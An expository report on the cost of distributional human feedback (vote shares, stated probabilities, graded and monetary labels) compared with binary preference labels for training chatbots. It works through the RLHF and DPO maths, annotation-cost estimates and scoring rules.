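# The cost of distributional feedback compared with binary preference labels, and how active learning can reduce it

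## Binary preference labels and distributional feedback

Preference training is the stage of building a chatbot that uses people's judgments of its answers to shape its behavior. An annotator typically reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A binary preference label records that choice, but not how strongly or how surely the annotator preferred the winner. Distributional feedback is any human feedback that records a spread of judgments or a degree of preference, such as how a group of people divides, how sure one person is, or how much better one response is. Some of these richer labels cost far more than others, and whether one is worth its cost depends on what it measures and how the training method can use it.

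### How a label trains a model

With binary preference labels, each unit of training data consists of a prompt, two responses and a record of which response was preferred. In one example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback on language models from 1,500 people in 75 countries, the prompt is a question about who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses this pair as its running example. Meta collected more than a million such comparisons for its Llama 2 chatbot, according to *Llama 2* (2023).

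Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on good answers that people have written. Preference labels come after that, partly because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the labels to train a reward model. This is usually a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single score for the response. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the chatbot so that its responses score higher. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting point, because one that drifts too far can exploit the reward model's errors.

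To get from choices to scores, one needs an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. If the two responses have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, and $d = r_1 - r_2$ is the first response's lead, then

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the lead, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. Comparisons therefore cannot determine an absolute level of quality.

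*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to skip the reward model, known by its initials as DPO. The derivation is short. RLHF maximises the expected score minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the chatbot has moved from a reference model (the KL divergence). For any scoring function $r$, that problem has a known solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

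where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability a model gives to response $y$ on prompt $x$, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, and both responses in a pair share a prompt, so it cancels in the lead:

$$d = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right].$$

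DPO uses the chatbot's own probabilities in place of the scores and trains the chatbot directly on the labels. The points below about $d$ therefore apply to both reward models and DPO.

### Soft labels and single votes

Let $z$ be the label: 1 if the annotator chose the first response, 0 if the second. Both methods minimise the cross-entropy loss,

$$\ell(z,d) = -z\log\sigma(d) - (1-z)\log\sigma(-d).$$

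For a binary label, one of the two terms is zero. The formula also works when $z$ is between 0 and 1, and such a target is a soft label. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes the simplest way to get one, which is to ask several people and average their votes. This average, the vote share, estimates the share in the whole population of interest.

A little algebra shows what a soft label adds. Since $\log\sigma(d) = d + \log\sigma(-d)$, the loss simplifies to

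$$\ell(z,d) = \log(1+e^{d}) - z\,d.$$

The label appears once, multiplied by the lead. For any fixed scores, the loss is a straight line in $z$.

If six of eight annotators choose the first response, each of their votes contributes $\log(1+e^d) - d$ to the loss, and each of the other two contributes $\log(1+e^d)$. The average of the eight is $\log(1+e^d) - \tfrac{6}{8}d$, which equals the loss for the soft label 0.75. The two losses are equal at every value of $d$, so their gradients are too, and both push the lead towards about 1.1, where $\sigma(d) = 0.75$. Storing the vote share therefore gives the optimiser no more information than averaging the loss over the eight separate votes.

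Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, prove that any two labelling scales give the same expected loss, provided the labels on each scale average out to the population vote share. A single vote from a randomly chosen person meets that condition. It has the same expected value as the mean of eight votes, but more noise. At a population share of 0.75, the variance of one vote is about 0.19, against 0.023 for the mean of eight. Under this loss, the seven extra votes therefore add precision about one pair, when the same seven annotations could have gone to seven new pairs.

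Training on vote shares and training on single votes can produce different networks even when the expected loss is the same. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, compared the two on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs that many people have classified. They trained one network on the vote shares and another on single votes, drawn afresh from those shares at each pass through the data. With only five votes per image, the network trained on single votes was slightly better at predicting the full human distribution (a loss of 0.560 against 0.586). With all the votes available, there was no significant difference. The study gives no reason to think that vote shares help by themselves, but it is weak evidence about language models because it used images and the five-vote comparison rests on five training runs per method.

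The equivalence holds for cross-entropy, but not for every loss. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* proposes multiplying the lead $d$ by $2z-1$ inside the sigmoid, so that the loss becomes $-\log\sigma((2z-1)d)$. An evenly split pair then has no effect on training, whereas under cross-entropy it pulls the two responses towards equal scores. Because this loss is not linear in $z$, averaging it over eight single votes gives ordinary DPO, so a developer who wants the new behaviour needs the vote share.

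A model that gives each response one score can learn only the mean of the votes, because votes enter the loss only through their mean. It cannot distinguish a pair on which six people firmly prefer the first response and two firmly prefer the second from a pair on which all eight are unsure and would each pick the first response 75% of the time. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes fitting a single-score model to everyone's pooled judgments as the standard approach.

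Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with ample data and pairs drawn uniformly at random, the learned scores rank responses by their average probability of being preferred to the alternatives, a voting rule known as the Borda count. That ranking can differ from the ranking by average benefit to people. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns to say less about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, because most of its users are well off and prefer other content.

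### Forms of distributional feedback

The Pell Grant case is a good test of the richer labels. Suppose a student asks how to pay for college. The first response covers merit scholarships and savings plans, and the second explains the Pell Grant. Six of the eight annotators come from high-income families and two from low-income ones. The answers in the table are invented but plausible.

| Form of feedback | What it measures | Answers for this pair |
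|---|---|---|
| Votes from several people | Differences between people, mixed with each person's inconsistency | 6 of 8 for the first response |
| One person's stated probability | That person's doubt | All eight are at least 95% sure of their own choice |
| Graded label | Size of the improvement, if the instructions make that clear | Six say the first is "slightly better"; two say the second is "much better" |
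| Value in money | Size of the improvement, in units that compare across prompts | Six would pay 10 cents for the first; two would pay 20 dollars for the second |

Six of the eight people prefer the first response, a vote share of 0.75, but each person is certain of their own preference. Asking any one of them for a probability would therefore not reveal the split. When their preferences are measured in dollars, the second response is ahead by an average of just under 5 dollars across all eight people.

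Binary labels can fail to show how large an improvement is, even when annotators agree on which response is better. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare a response that fixes an obvious spelling mistake with one that corrects dangerous medical advice. Both would win nearly every vote, so the Bradley-Terry model gives both improvements the same importance. They propose asking annotators how much they would pay for the better response, on the grounds that 5 dollars is worth five times as much as 1 dollar, whereas a 5 on a rating scale is not five times a 1. These amounts also depend on wealth, since a poorer annotator may name a smaller sum for a larger benefit. Whitfill and Slocum rescale each annotator's figures to make them comparable, and they aim to recover the developer's priorities, which is easier than weighing one person's interests against another's.

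Graded labels are the hardest of the four to interpret, because the same option can record the size of a preference, the annotator's doubt or expected disagreement among people, depending on the instructions. Llama 2's annotators marked how much they preferred the response they chose. According to *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024), the lowest option was "negligibly better/unsure", which could mean either that the response was a small improvement or that the annotator was unsure. Liu and colleagues, in the paper on ordinal feedback, suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. This gives the label a number that can be used directly in the loss, but the label then records one annotator's estimate of that percentage.

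Developers have often collected graded preferences and then discarded most of the detail. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes early work that used an eight-point preference scale but reduced each rating to a binary signal before training the reward model. Liu and colleagues report that Meta collected four grades of preference for Llama 3, merged the top two and discarded the other two.

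### Disagreement, uncertainty and active learning

A reward model may predict 50% for a new pair because of either model uncertainty or annotator disagreement. Model uncertainty is uncertainty that more labels can reduce. For example, if the training data contained nothing similar to the pair, a hundred votes might move the prediction to 95%. Annotator disagreement means that people split on such pairs. If the training data contained thousands of similar pairs with split votes, a hundred more would just confirm the 50%, because more labels measure disagreement but do not remove it.

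Split votes need some unpacking too. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, which comes from slips and unclear guidelines, from signal, which comes from annotators' own beliefs and experience. The trouble is telling them apart in the data. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three populations that would all produce an even split:

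- everyone is inconsistent and picks either response half the time;
- half the people always pick the first response and half always pick the second;
- nobody has a preference, and the forced choice turns ties into coin flips.

No number of single anonymous votes can distinguish the three populations. Asking each person twice can identify the one with a lasting split, because its members give the same answer both times, while members of the other two contradict themselves half the time. Detecting the hidden ties requires letting annotators say they have no preference. The proof requires a person's second answer to be independent of the first, given their settled view, so inconsistent annotators who repeat their first answer from memory would appear to have a settled preference.

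Few existing datasets allow even a basic check. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that preference datasets with several annotators per item rarely keep each person's own label, and that in PRISM no two people rated the same item. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public datasets that have enough annotations per pair to build soft labels, but a soft label alone doesn't distinguish the three populations.

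Active learning uses the current model to choose which examples people label next, whereas ordinary training uses a set fixed in advance. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that its main aim is to reduce the model's uncertainty quickly and so reach a given level of performance with fewer labels.

In *LLM Fine-Tuning with Distributional Feedback*, a manuscript dated May 2025, Koroleva and Mikhailova propose training on the full spread of people's scores. One limitation they list is that distributional feedback needs more human annotations per example than binary preferences do, which raises the cost of collecting data. They suggest that active learning might help by focusing annotators on the most informative examples.

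This claim is too broad to apply to distributional feedback in general. Their own method, which they tested with seven to ten annotators per response, collects scores from several people and a strength of preference from each. Only the use of several people multiplies the number of annotations. When one person adds a percentage, a grade or a sum of money to a choice, they still label the pair once, and the only extra cost is the time the harder question takes. Active learning likewise involves two separate decisions, which pairs to label at all and which pairs to give additional votes.

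## Why richer labels cost more to collect

An annotator has to read the prompt and both responses before judging a pair. When the responses are long, this reading takes most of the labelling time, whatever the question. The same annotator can then answer a second question without repeating the reading, whereas a second annotator would have to do all of it.

### The parts of the cost

Suppose a developer wants $N$ usable pairs with votes from $K$ annotators on each. The average cost of a usable pair is

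$$C = \frac{g + K\left[w\,(t_{\text{read}} + t_{\text{choose}} + t_{\text{extra}}) + q\right]}{1-\delta} + \frac{Mf}{N},$$

where $w$ is the annotators' wage, $M$ is the number of annotators on the team, and the other symbols stand for the costs in the table.

| Cost | Symbol | When the developer pays it |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the two responses | $g$ | Once per pair |
| Reading them | $t_{\text{read}}$ | $K$ times per pair |
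| Choosing one | $t_{\text{choose}}$ | $K$ times per pair |
| Giving the extra answer (a grade, a percentage, a sum of money) | $t_{\text{extra}}$ | $K$ times per pair; zero for a binary label |
| Checking the quality of a vote | $q$ | $K$ times per pair, if someone checks every vote |
| Recruiting and training | $f$ | Once per annotator |
| Discarded work | $\delta$, the share of labelled pairs thrown away | Raises the cost of every pair that remains |

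Recruitment and training costs depend on the size of the team, not on the number of votes. A team of 20 can give eight votes on every pair without new hires, although the work will take eight times as long as collecting one vote per pair.

Producing the responses usually costs little. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) spent the equivalent of 15.56 dollars generating 105,882 pairs of chatbot responses and the conversations leading up to them, or about a hundredth of a cent per pair. They used a small model with 8 billion parameters, but the cost stays low even for demanding work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had AI models do professional tasks such as drafting legal documents and building spreadsheets. Their figures imply that GPT-5 cost about 76 cents per task, while an expert's time to review the result cost 86 dollars.

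The developer pays for seven readings whether it collects seven more votes on an old pair or one vote on each of seven new pairs. Since $g$ is so small, the total cost is about the same.

### A worked example

In this illustrative example, an annotator earns 20 dollars an hour and takes 120 seconds to read a pair and 10 seconds to choose. A graded label takes 8% longer than a binary one. The example counts only the annotators' time.

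| Labels on each pair | Time per pair | Cost per pair | Cost of 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One binary label | 130 seconds | $0.72 | $7,222 |
| One graded label | 140 seconds | $0.78 | $7,800 |
| Eight binary labels | 1,040 seconds | $5.78 | $57,778 |

Using graded instead of binary labels adds 578 dollars to the total. Using eight annotators instead of one adds 50,556 dollars, about 87 times as much, and 92% of that pays for people to read responses that someone else has already read. Collecting eight graded labels per pair would cost 62,400 dollars in total, because the extra 8% for grading applies to each annotator.

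The 8% is close to what researchers have measured for long responses. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) gave annotators a difficult question, a source document and two long answers. Choosing between the answers took 419 seconds on average. When annotators also highlighted the passages they liked or disliked, about five per response, and ticked reasons for each one, the task took 455 seconds, or 9% longer. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that the choice already required careful reading and an implicit judgment of what was good or bad, so recording those judgments added little time. Asking for a value in money adds a similar 6 to 10%.

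The assumed wage is high for routine labelling. *TRACER* (2026), a study of simulated chatbot users, paid trained annotators 50 yuan an hour, or about 7 dollars. *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for searching through text and images, paid a base rate of 7 dollars to annotators working in their own academic subjects. At 7 dollars an hour, one vote in the example would cost 25 cents and eight would cost 2 dollars, which is still eight times as much.

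### Published prices for people and models

A model judge, a language model that labels pairs in place of a person, has been cheaper than a human annotator in every published comparison in this report. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated that a label costs $0.67 from a human and $0.06 from GPT-4. They based both estimates on 2023 list prices rather than actual payments. For the human label, they assumed that an annotator reads a Reddit post and two summaries, 304 words in all, at Google Cloud's rate of about 11 cents per 50 words. For the model label, they assumed that GPT-4 reads the material twice, with the summaries in reverse order the second time, because model judges can favour a response for its position.

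*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Chinese company Tencent, puts the price of human labeling at 6.3 yuan per pair with three annotators, or 2.1 yuan (roughly 30 US cents) per vote. Its model judge, a version of ChatGPT, compared all nine responses to a prompt for 0.32 yuan, which is less than 0.01 yuan for each of the 36 pairs. The paper puts the human cost of the same 36 pairs at about 150 yuan, but at 6.3 yuan each they would cost nearly 227. The model is hundreds of times cheaper on either figure.

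More recent prices for human labels vary widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built a large preference dataset for reward models, estimates that human annotation costs 0.10 to 0.70 dollars per pair and takes 10 seconds to 5 minutes. The single vote in the worked example costs 0.72 dollars, just above that range.

Banerjee and colleagues use a higher price for human labelling, 1.30 dollars per example, and compare it with about 1 cent for a conversation labelled by a model and 2 cents for a summary. The model prices include generating the responses and come from a commercial price list archived in July 2026. The human price is much less certain. They calculated it by dividing the bill for a 2022 red-teaming project, at least 60,000 dollars, by the number of examples. In that project, people tried to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, which is more work than comparing two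 finished responses, so 1.30 dollars probably overstates the price of a simple comparison of the same length.

These estimates put the human price at about 11 times the model price in 2023 and over 100 times in 2026. An increase is believable because the price of running language models has fallen, but the two ratios are not directly comparable because they use different models, texts and ways of pricing human work. The gap is also large for short texts. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, human labels cost 8.3 cents each, while GPT-5.2 labelled nearly 26,000 comments for 28 dollars, or about a tenth of a cent per comment. Those labels put single comments into categories, so their prices are a better guide to the cost of brief judgments than to the cost of preference labels.

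Repeated votes from a model judge are cheap enough for developers to buy routinely. The 1-cent label in Banerjee and colleagues' study is a majority vote over 32 judgments, each costing about three hundredths of a cent. The judge wrote out its reasoning each time, and writing accounted for about three quarters of the judging cost, so reading is a smaller share of the cost than it is for people. However, 32 votes from one model measure how consistent that model is, not how people's preferences are divided.

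None of these prices shows what the largest AI developers spend. People outside these companies don't even know the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

### When the example fails

Labelling times depend heavily on the material. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) timed people choosing between paintings, and *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) timed 21 evaluators judging chatbot conversations. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had practising lawyers compare legal documents written by a language model. The table lists these timings with the two from 2025 and converts them all to costs at 20 dollars an hour, far less than the experts would charge.

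| Source | Material | Time per judgment | Cost at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* | Two paintings | 10.7 seconds | $0.06 |
| *PERSONAJUDGE* | Chatbot conversation | 56 to 57 seconds | $0.31 |
| Yang and colleagues | Two legal documents | 1.9 minutes (median) | $0.64 |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Two long answers and a source document | 7 minutes | $2.33 |
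| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professional work with reference files | 109 minutes | $36 |

Asking an extra question raises the cost of a label proportionally more when responses are short, because answering it takes a fixed number of seconds. If reading took 10 seconds instead of 120, the 10 extra seconds for a grade would raise the cost by about 50%. In the painting study, people took 27.3 seconds to rate one painting directly, more than twice as long as they took to choose between two. The study was apparently very small, with about seven participants per method, so the exact ratio means little. Still, when there is almost nothing to read, a richer answer can easily become the main expense. Even then, having eight annotators label the same item costs eight times as much as having one.

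Wages and recruitment matter much more for expert tasks. Yang and colleagues valued the time of lawyers recruited through a data company at 125 dollars an hour and that of lawyers at large firms at 1,000 dollars. Many of the lawyers worked for free, so these rates are estimates of what their time was worth. At those rates, a comparison that takes just under two minutes costs 4 dollars or 32 dollars. Patwardhan and colleagues put the cost of a review at 86 dollars, based on median wages in each occupation, but they expect this understates the market price of people as experienced as theirs. Their experts had at least four years of experience and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Eight reviews of one piece of work would cost nearly 700 dollars, not counting the cost of recruiting, screening and training the experts.

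The lawyers' time per comparison is low partly because each lawyer read three documents and could then judge all three pairs without rereading. The saving grows with the number of responses, and nine responses give 36 pairs. But the comparisons from one reading all concern the same prompt and come from the same person, so they don't show how a population divides.

**Long agent transcripts.** An AI agent works through a task in many steps, such as running code or searching the web, so its transcript can be long. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset in which people check errors flagged by model judges, reports about 20 minutes per transcript for one set of tasks and 30 for another. If each transcript takes as long in a comparison as it does alone, comparing two could take 40 to 60 minutes and cost 13 to 20 dollars at the wage in the example. Eight votes would cost 107 to 160 dollars per pair.

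Checking labels can cost more than producing them. *MAADBench* (2026) describes a dataset in which one annotator spent 35 minutes finding errors in a transcript, and four more people then spent 20 minutes each verifying the result. This took 115 minutes and cost about 38 dollars, with verification making up 70% of the total. For a second dataset, the paper estimates 27.5 minutes and 9.20 dollars per transcript. These are error labels, which a verifier can check against a right answer. Preferences often have no right answer, so checks on preference labels tend to look for carelessness and may take less time.

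**Demanding scales and extra questions.** An extra question can add much more than the 9% that CH-Wang and colleagues found. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, evaluators gave a judgment in under a minute, then took another 4.6 to 5.1 minutes to explain their reasoning aloud. They spent part of that time going over the conversation again. In Yang and colleagues' study, scoring one document against a rubric (a list of criteria with points for each) took a median of 4.7 minutes, two and a half times as long as comparing two documents. The rubric scores matched the intended order of quality in 54% of cases, compared with 67% for the comparisons.

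Annotators can also answer only a limited number of questions each time they read an item. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes a project in which people compared images of public spaces by moving a slider for each of several criteria. Showing all six criteria at once tired the annotators, so the researchers showed three at a time. Collecting all six would then take at least two viewings of each pair, which is the repeated work that asking extra questions was meant to avoid.

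Annotators also need practice with some scales before their answers are usable. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) had graduate students search agent transcripts for the step that caused a failure, after a trial on 100 transcripts to refine the procedure. *Counsel* began with 15 transcripts that all three annotators labelled. Annotators would probably need similar practice to estimate what share of the population would agree with them, whereas most people can choose between two answers with short instructions.

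### What published prices leave out

Most of the prices above cover only the time spent labelling. Lee and colleagues state that their estimate omits annotator training, experts' higher pay and the work of setting up a model judge. For human labelling, Banerjee and colleagues count only annotators' labour.

The missing items can be a large share of the total. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* gives an unusually full breakdown of its labelling costs, which came to about 312 pounds. The main round of labelling cost 162 pounds, the platform fee 78, a pilot round 54 and an entry test 18. An estimate based only on the main round's wages would have missed almost half the total.

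A low price per label can also mean that the work took longer than the pay covered. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), crowdworkers answered 20 two-way questions for $1.45, about 7 cents each. The researchers had planned for 10 minutes of work at $8.70 an hour, but the task took 26 minutes on average, so the workers earned $3.33 an hour. At the planned wage, each answer would have cost 19 cents.

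A price per label rarely includes the cost of discarded labels, which grows when several people vote on each pair. In the worked example, discarding a pair wastes 72 cents if it has one vote and 5.78 dollars if it has eight. For *HPSv3* (2025), a reward model for images, annotators first had to match the consensus of professional artists on 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 of them then judged each pair, but the developers trained only on pairs where confidence in the winner was above 95%. They had paid to learn how opinion was spread on every pair, and used that information mainly to remove the pairs on which people disagreed. *LongRCA Bench* excluded only 60 of 1,200 transcripts, which raised the cost of each remaining transcript by about 5%.

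Leaving out fixed costs overstates the relative cost of extra votes. If hiring and training a team cost 5,000 dollars in the worked example, the total for 10,000 pairs would be 12,222 dollars with one vote each and 62,778 dollars with eight. Eight votes would then cost about five times as much as one, instead of eight times. Including fixed costs doesn't improve the comparison for a graded scale, which could cost noticeably more than a binary choice if it needs its own training.

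Richer labels also take longer to collect, and a price per label doesn't reflect that delay. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over roughly nine months. At that pace, collecting one vote on each of 10,000 pairs would take three to five weeks. Collecting eight votes on each would take 27 to 40 weeks, and the developer may have replaced the model that wrote the responses by then.

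## Measuring how sure one annotator is

A binary label is 1 whether the annotator is 55% or 95% sure that the first response is better. Storing the percentage instead turns one person's answer into a soft label. Training on a soft label sets a finite target for the gap between the two responses' scores, whereas training on a binary label pushes the gap up without limit.

How much the percentage helps depends on why single votes are noisy. Suppose person $i$ would pick the first response with probability $q_i$ each time they judged the pair afresh. The variance of one vote from a randomly chosen person has two parts:

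$$\text{Var}(z) = \mathbb{E}[q_i(1-q_i)] + \text{Var}(q_i).$$

The first part of the variance comes from each person's inconsistency, and the second comes from differences between people. If annotators accurately state their probability $q_i$ of picking the first response, using it in place of their vote removes the first part and leaves the second. If everyone would pick the first response 75% of the time, inconsistency accounts for the whole variance of 0.19, and one person's stated probability gives the exact population vote share.

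Stated probabilities help much less in the Pell Grant example. If six of the eight annotators are 95% sure of the first response and two are 95% sure of the second, each annotator's own inconsistency accounts for only 0.05 of a variance of 0.20. One stated probability is then worth about 1.3 votes. At 130 seconds per vote, as in the worked example, the percentage is worth collecting only if it adds less than about 40 seconds.

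### The CIFAR-10S experiment

In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) asked annotators to state probabilities for 1,000 photographs from the CIFAR-10H dataset. About 51 people had already assigned each photograph to one of ten classes. Collins and colleagues picked mostly hard cases, including the 886 photographs on which those earlier annotators had disagreed most. They recruited 248 people in the United States through the crowdsourcing site Prolific, and each person labelled 25 photographs. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10S, contains 6,200 labels, or about six per photograph.

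For each photograph, an annotator gave:

- the most probable class, with a percentage;
- the second most probable class, with a percentage, if they wanted to name one;
- any classes that the photograph definitely did not show.

These answers often leave some probability unassigned. Suppose an annotator gives 70% to "truck" and 20% to "automobile". The simplest option is to spread the other 10% evenly over the remaining eight classes, at 1.25% each. But if the annotator has ruled out the six animal classes, only "airplane" and "ship" remain, and each gets 5%. CIFAR-10S uses this second method. When annotators assigned 100% to one or two classes without ruling out all the others, Collins and colleagues reserved a small share for the classes still possible.

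They trained three types of image-recognition network, five times each, on about 7,000 photographs. Only 900 of these had the new labels, and the rest kept their original single class. The table shows how well the networks predicted the votes on 3,000 other photographs.

| Labels on the 900 photographs | Cross-entropy (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| One original class | 2.026 ± 0.18 |
| Equal probability for every class | 1.599 ± 0.13 |
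| Votes from about 51 people | 1.325 ± 0.07 |
| Stated probabilities from about six people | 1.369 ± 0.07 |

The 95% intervals in the last two rows overlap, so six people who stated probabilities did about as well as 51 who voted. But labels that gave every class the same probability, and so contained no information about the photograph, achieved about two thirds of the improvement. So much of the benefit seems to come from making the network less certain.

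A standard technique called label smoothing does this without annotators. It moves a fixed 5% of the probability away from the original class and spreads it over all ten. Label smoothing scored 1.368 ± 0.19, and the stated probabilities scored 1.281 ± 0.06 in the matching comparison, where the network saw one annotator's label at a time. Those intervals overlap too, and label smoothing did slightly better on calibration and on resistance to adversarial attacks (small changes to an image meant to fool the network). On the 100 photographs that Collins and colleagues held back from their own dataset, the stated probabilities had the better average on all three measures, but the intervals again overlapped.

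Stated probabilities had the clearest advantage over a single chosen class when each photograph had only one annotator. The network's loss under adversarial attack was 12.57 with probabilities and 19.20 with a single class. The probabilities may not account for all of this gain, because in a separate test with six annotators, cross-entropy rose only from 1.281 to 1.300 when the researchers ignored the probabilities and kept just the two classes each person named.

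### Fewer people, more work

The median CIFAR-10S answer took 32 seconds. Collins and colleagues calculated a median of 1.8 seconds for the CIFAR-10H votes on the same photographs.

| | Votes (CIFAR-10H) | Stated probabilities (CIFAR-10S) |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators per photograph | 51 | 6 |
| Time per answer | 1.8 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Labour per photograph | 92 seconds | 192 seconds |
| Labour for 1,000 photographs | 25.5 hours | 53.3 hours |

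The number of annotators per photograph fell by 88%, but total labour more than doubled. For total labour to stay the same, each answer would have had to take about 15 seconds. The true gap is somewhat smaller, because the 1.8 seconds exclude the CIFAR-10H annotators' training phase. Collins and colleagues acknowledge the extra time as a serious limitation. They see the method as most useful where annotators are hard to recruit, such as in medicine.

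A shorter form that asks only for the top class and its percentage might save labour. It would take an estimated 77 seconds per photograph across six people, 16% less time than the 51 votes. Labels built from those two answers gave a cross-entropy of 1.320, compared with 1.293 for the votes, a difference well within the margin of error. But nobody timed the short form, and the estimate assumes that each of the five inputs on the full form took an equal share of the 32 seconds.

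The extra time would matter less for pairs of long chatbot responses, because annotators spend most of their time reading and, with only two options, need to give only one percentage. If typing that percentage took 6.4 seconds, the average for one input in CIFAR-10S, the time per pair in the worked example would rise by about 5%, from 130 to about 136 seconds.

Photographs have a right answer, which makes it harder to predict from them whether the percentage would improve a reward model. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) extends the approach to text classification. Annotators give each text a class, a confidence between 0 and 1 and, if they wish, a second class. This is closer to judging chatbot responses because people have to read, but they still sort single texts into categories. Neither experiment asked people how sure they were about a preference between two responses.

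### Overconfidence, rounding and changed answers

Stated probabilities are well calibrated if things people call 80% likely are true 80% of the time. Psychologists have documented many biases in such judgments. Collins and colleagues accept this but argue that careful questioning can still produce reliable answers, and that forcing an unsure person to name a single class hides the problem.

A model trained on an annotator's stated confidence learns their overconfidence too. An annotator who says 95% when 75% would be accurate pushes the lead towards 2.9 instead of 1.1. Asking the same person again doesn't help if they exaggerate every time. Binary votes are noisier, but the noise averages out over many votes.

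Rounding does little harm near the middle of the scale and a lot near the ends. Rounding 72% to 70% changes the target lead by only 0.1, but rounding 99% to 100% changes it from 4.6 to infinity, which makes the soft label an ordinary binary label. A developer could prevent this by capping stated probabilities at, say, 97%, but would then treat all answers above the cap alike.

If an annotator's mistakes follow a pattern, a developer can correct for them. When someone's "95%" answers are right only 80% of the time, the developer can record 0.8 instead. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* applies a Bayesian correction of this general kind to text-classification labels before merging them across annotators. This is harder for preferences, because there is usually no correct answer to check against. The developer could compare each stated probability with the same person's choice a week later,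 but that means paying for a second reading.

Annotators in CIFAR-10S judged two of their 25 photographs twice. About 7% changed their most probable class the second time. Those who kept the same class changed its probability by an average of 6%. The answers were fairly stable, but people gave both in one short session and may have remembered the first. The form also led to mistakes that a simple vote would not, such as ruling out the class that the annotator had just called most probable. The researchers discarded the work of people who did this repeatedly, which adds to the cost.

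Inconsistency may be a bigger problem for value judgments. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer such questions without holding a settled opinion. In two preference datasets, they found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some of that change could have happened because the removed annotators also held different opinions from the rest. If an annotator has no real preference, a percentage would make their guess look more precise than it is.

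### Paying for honest probabilities

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula that gives annotators the highest expected reward for reporting what they really believe. One common version pays a bonus of

$$1 - (z-p)^2$$

dollars, where $p$ is the stated probability and $z$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Take an annotator who believes that a photograph has a 70% chance of showing a truck.

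| Stated probability | Bonus if it is a truck | Bonus if it is not | Expected bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| 70% | $0.91 | $0.51 | $0.79 |
| 100% | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.70 |

The annotator earns the most on average by reporting their true belief, whatever it is. If they believe $q$ and report $p$, the expected bonus is $1 - q(1-q) - (p-q)^2$, which is highest when $p = q$. A simpler formula can reward exaggeration. Paying $p$ dollars when the event happens and $1-p$ when it doesn't would give an annotator who believes 70% an average of 58 cents for saying 70% and 70 cents for saying 100%.

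The incentive to avoid small errors is weak. An annotator who is 70% sure but says 80% loses only 1 cent on average, which may be too little to motivate much careful thought. A scoring rule also can't correct people who sincerely misjudge how sure they are, although they might improve over time if they see their scores.

The larger difficulty with preferences is that the rule needs an outcome to score the stated probability against. A developer could use the annotator's own choice on a later day, but annotators could then earn the full bonus by always saying 100% and repeating their first choice. The developer could instead use the vote of a randomly chosen second annotator. An annotator can't game that score alone, but the rule then rewards annotators for predicting other people's votes rather than for reporting how sure they are of their own.

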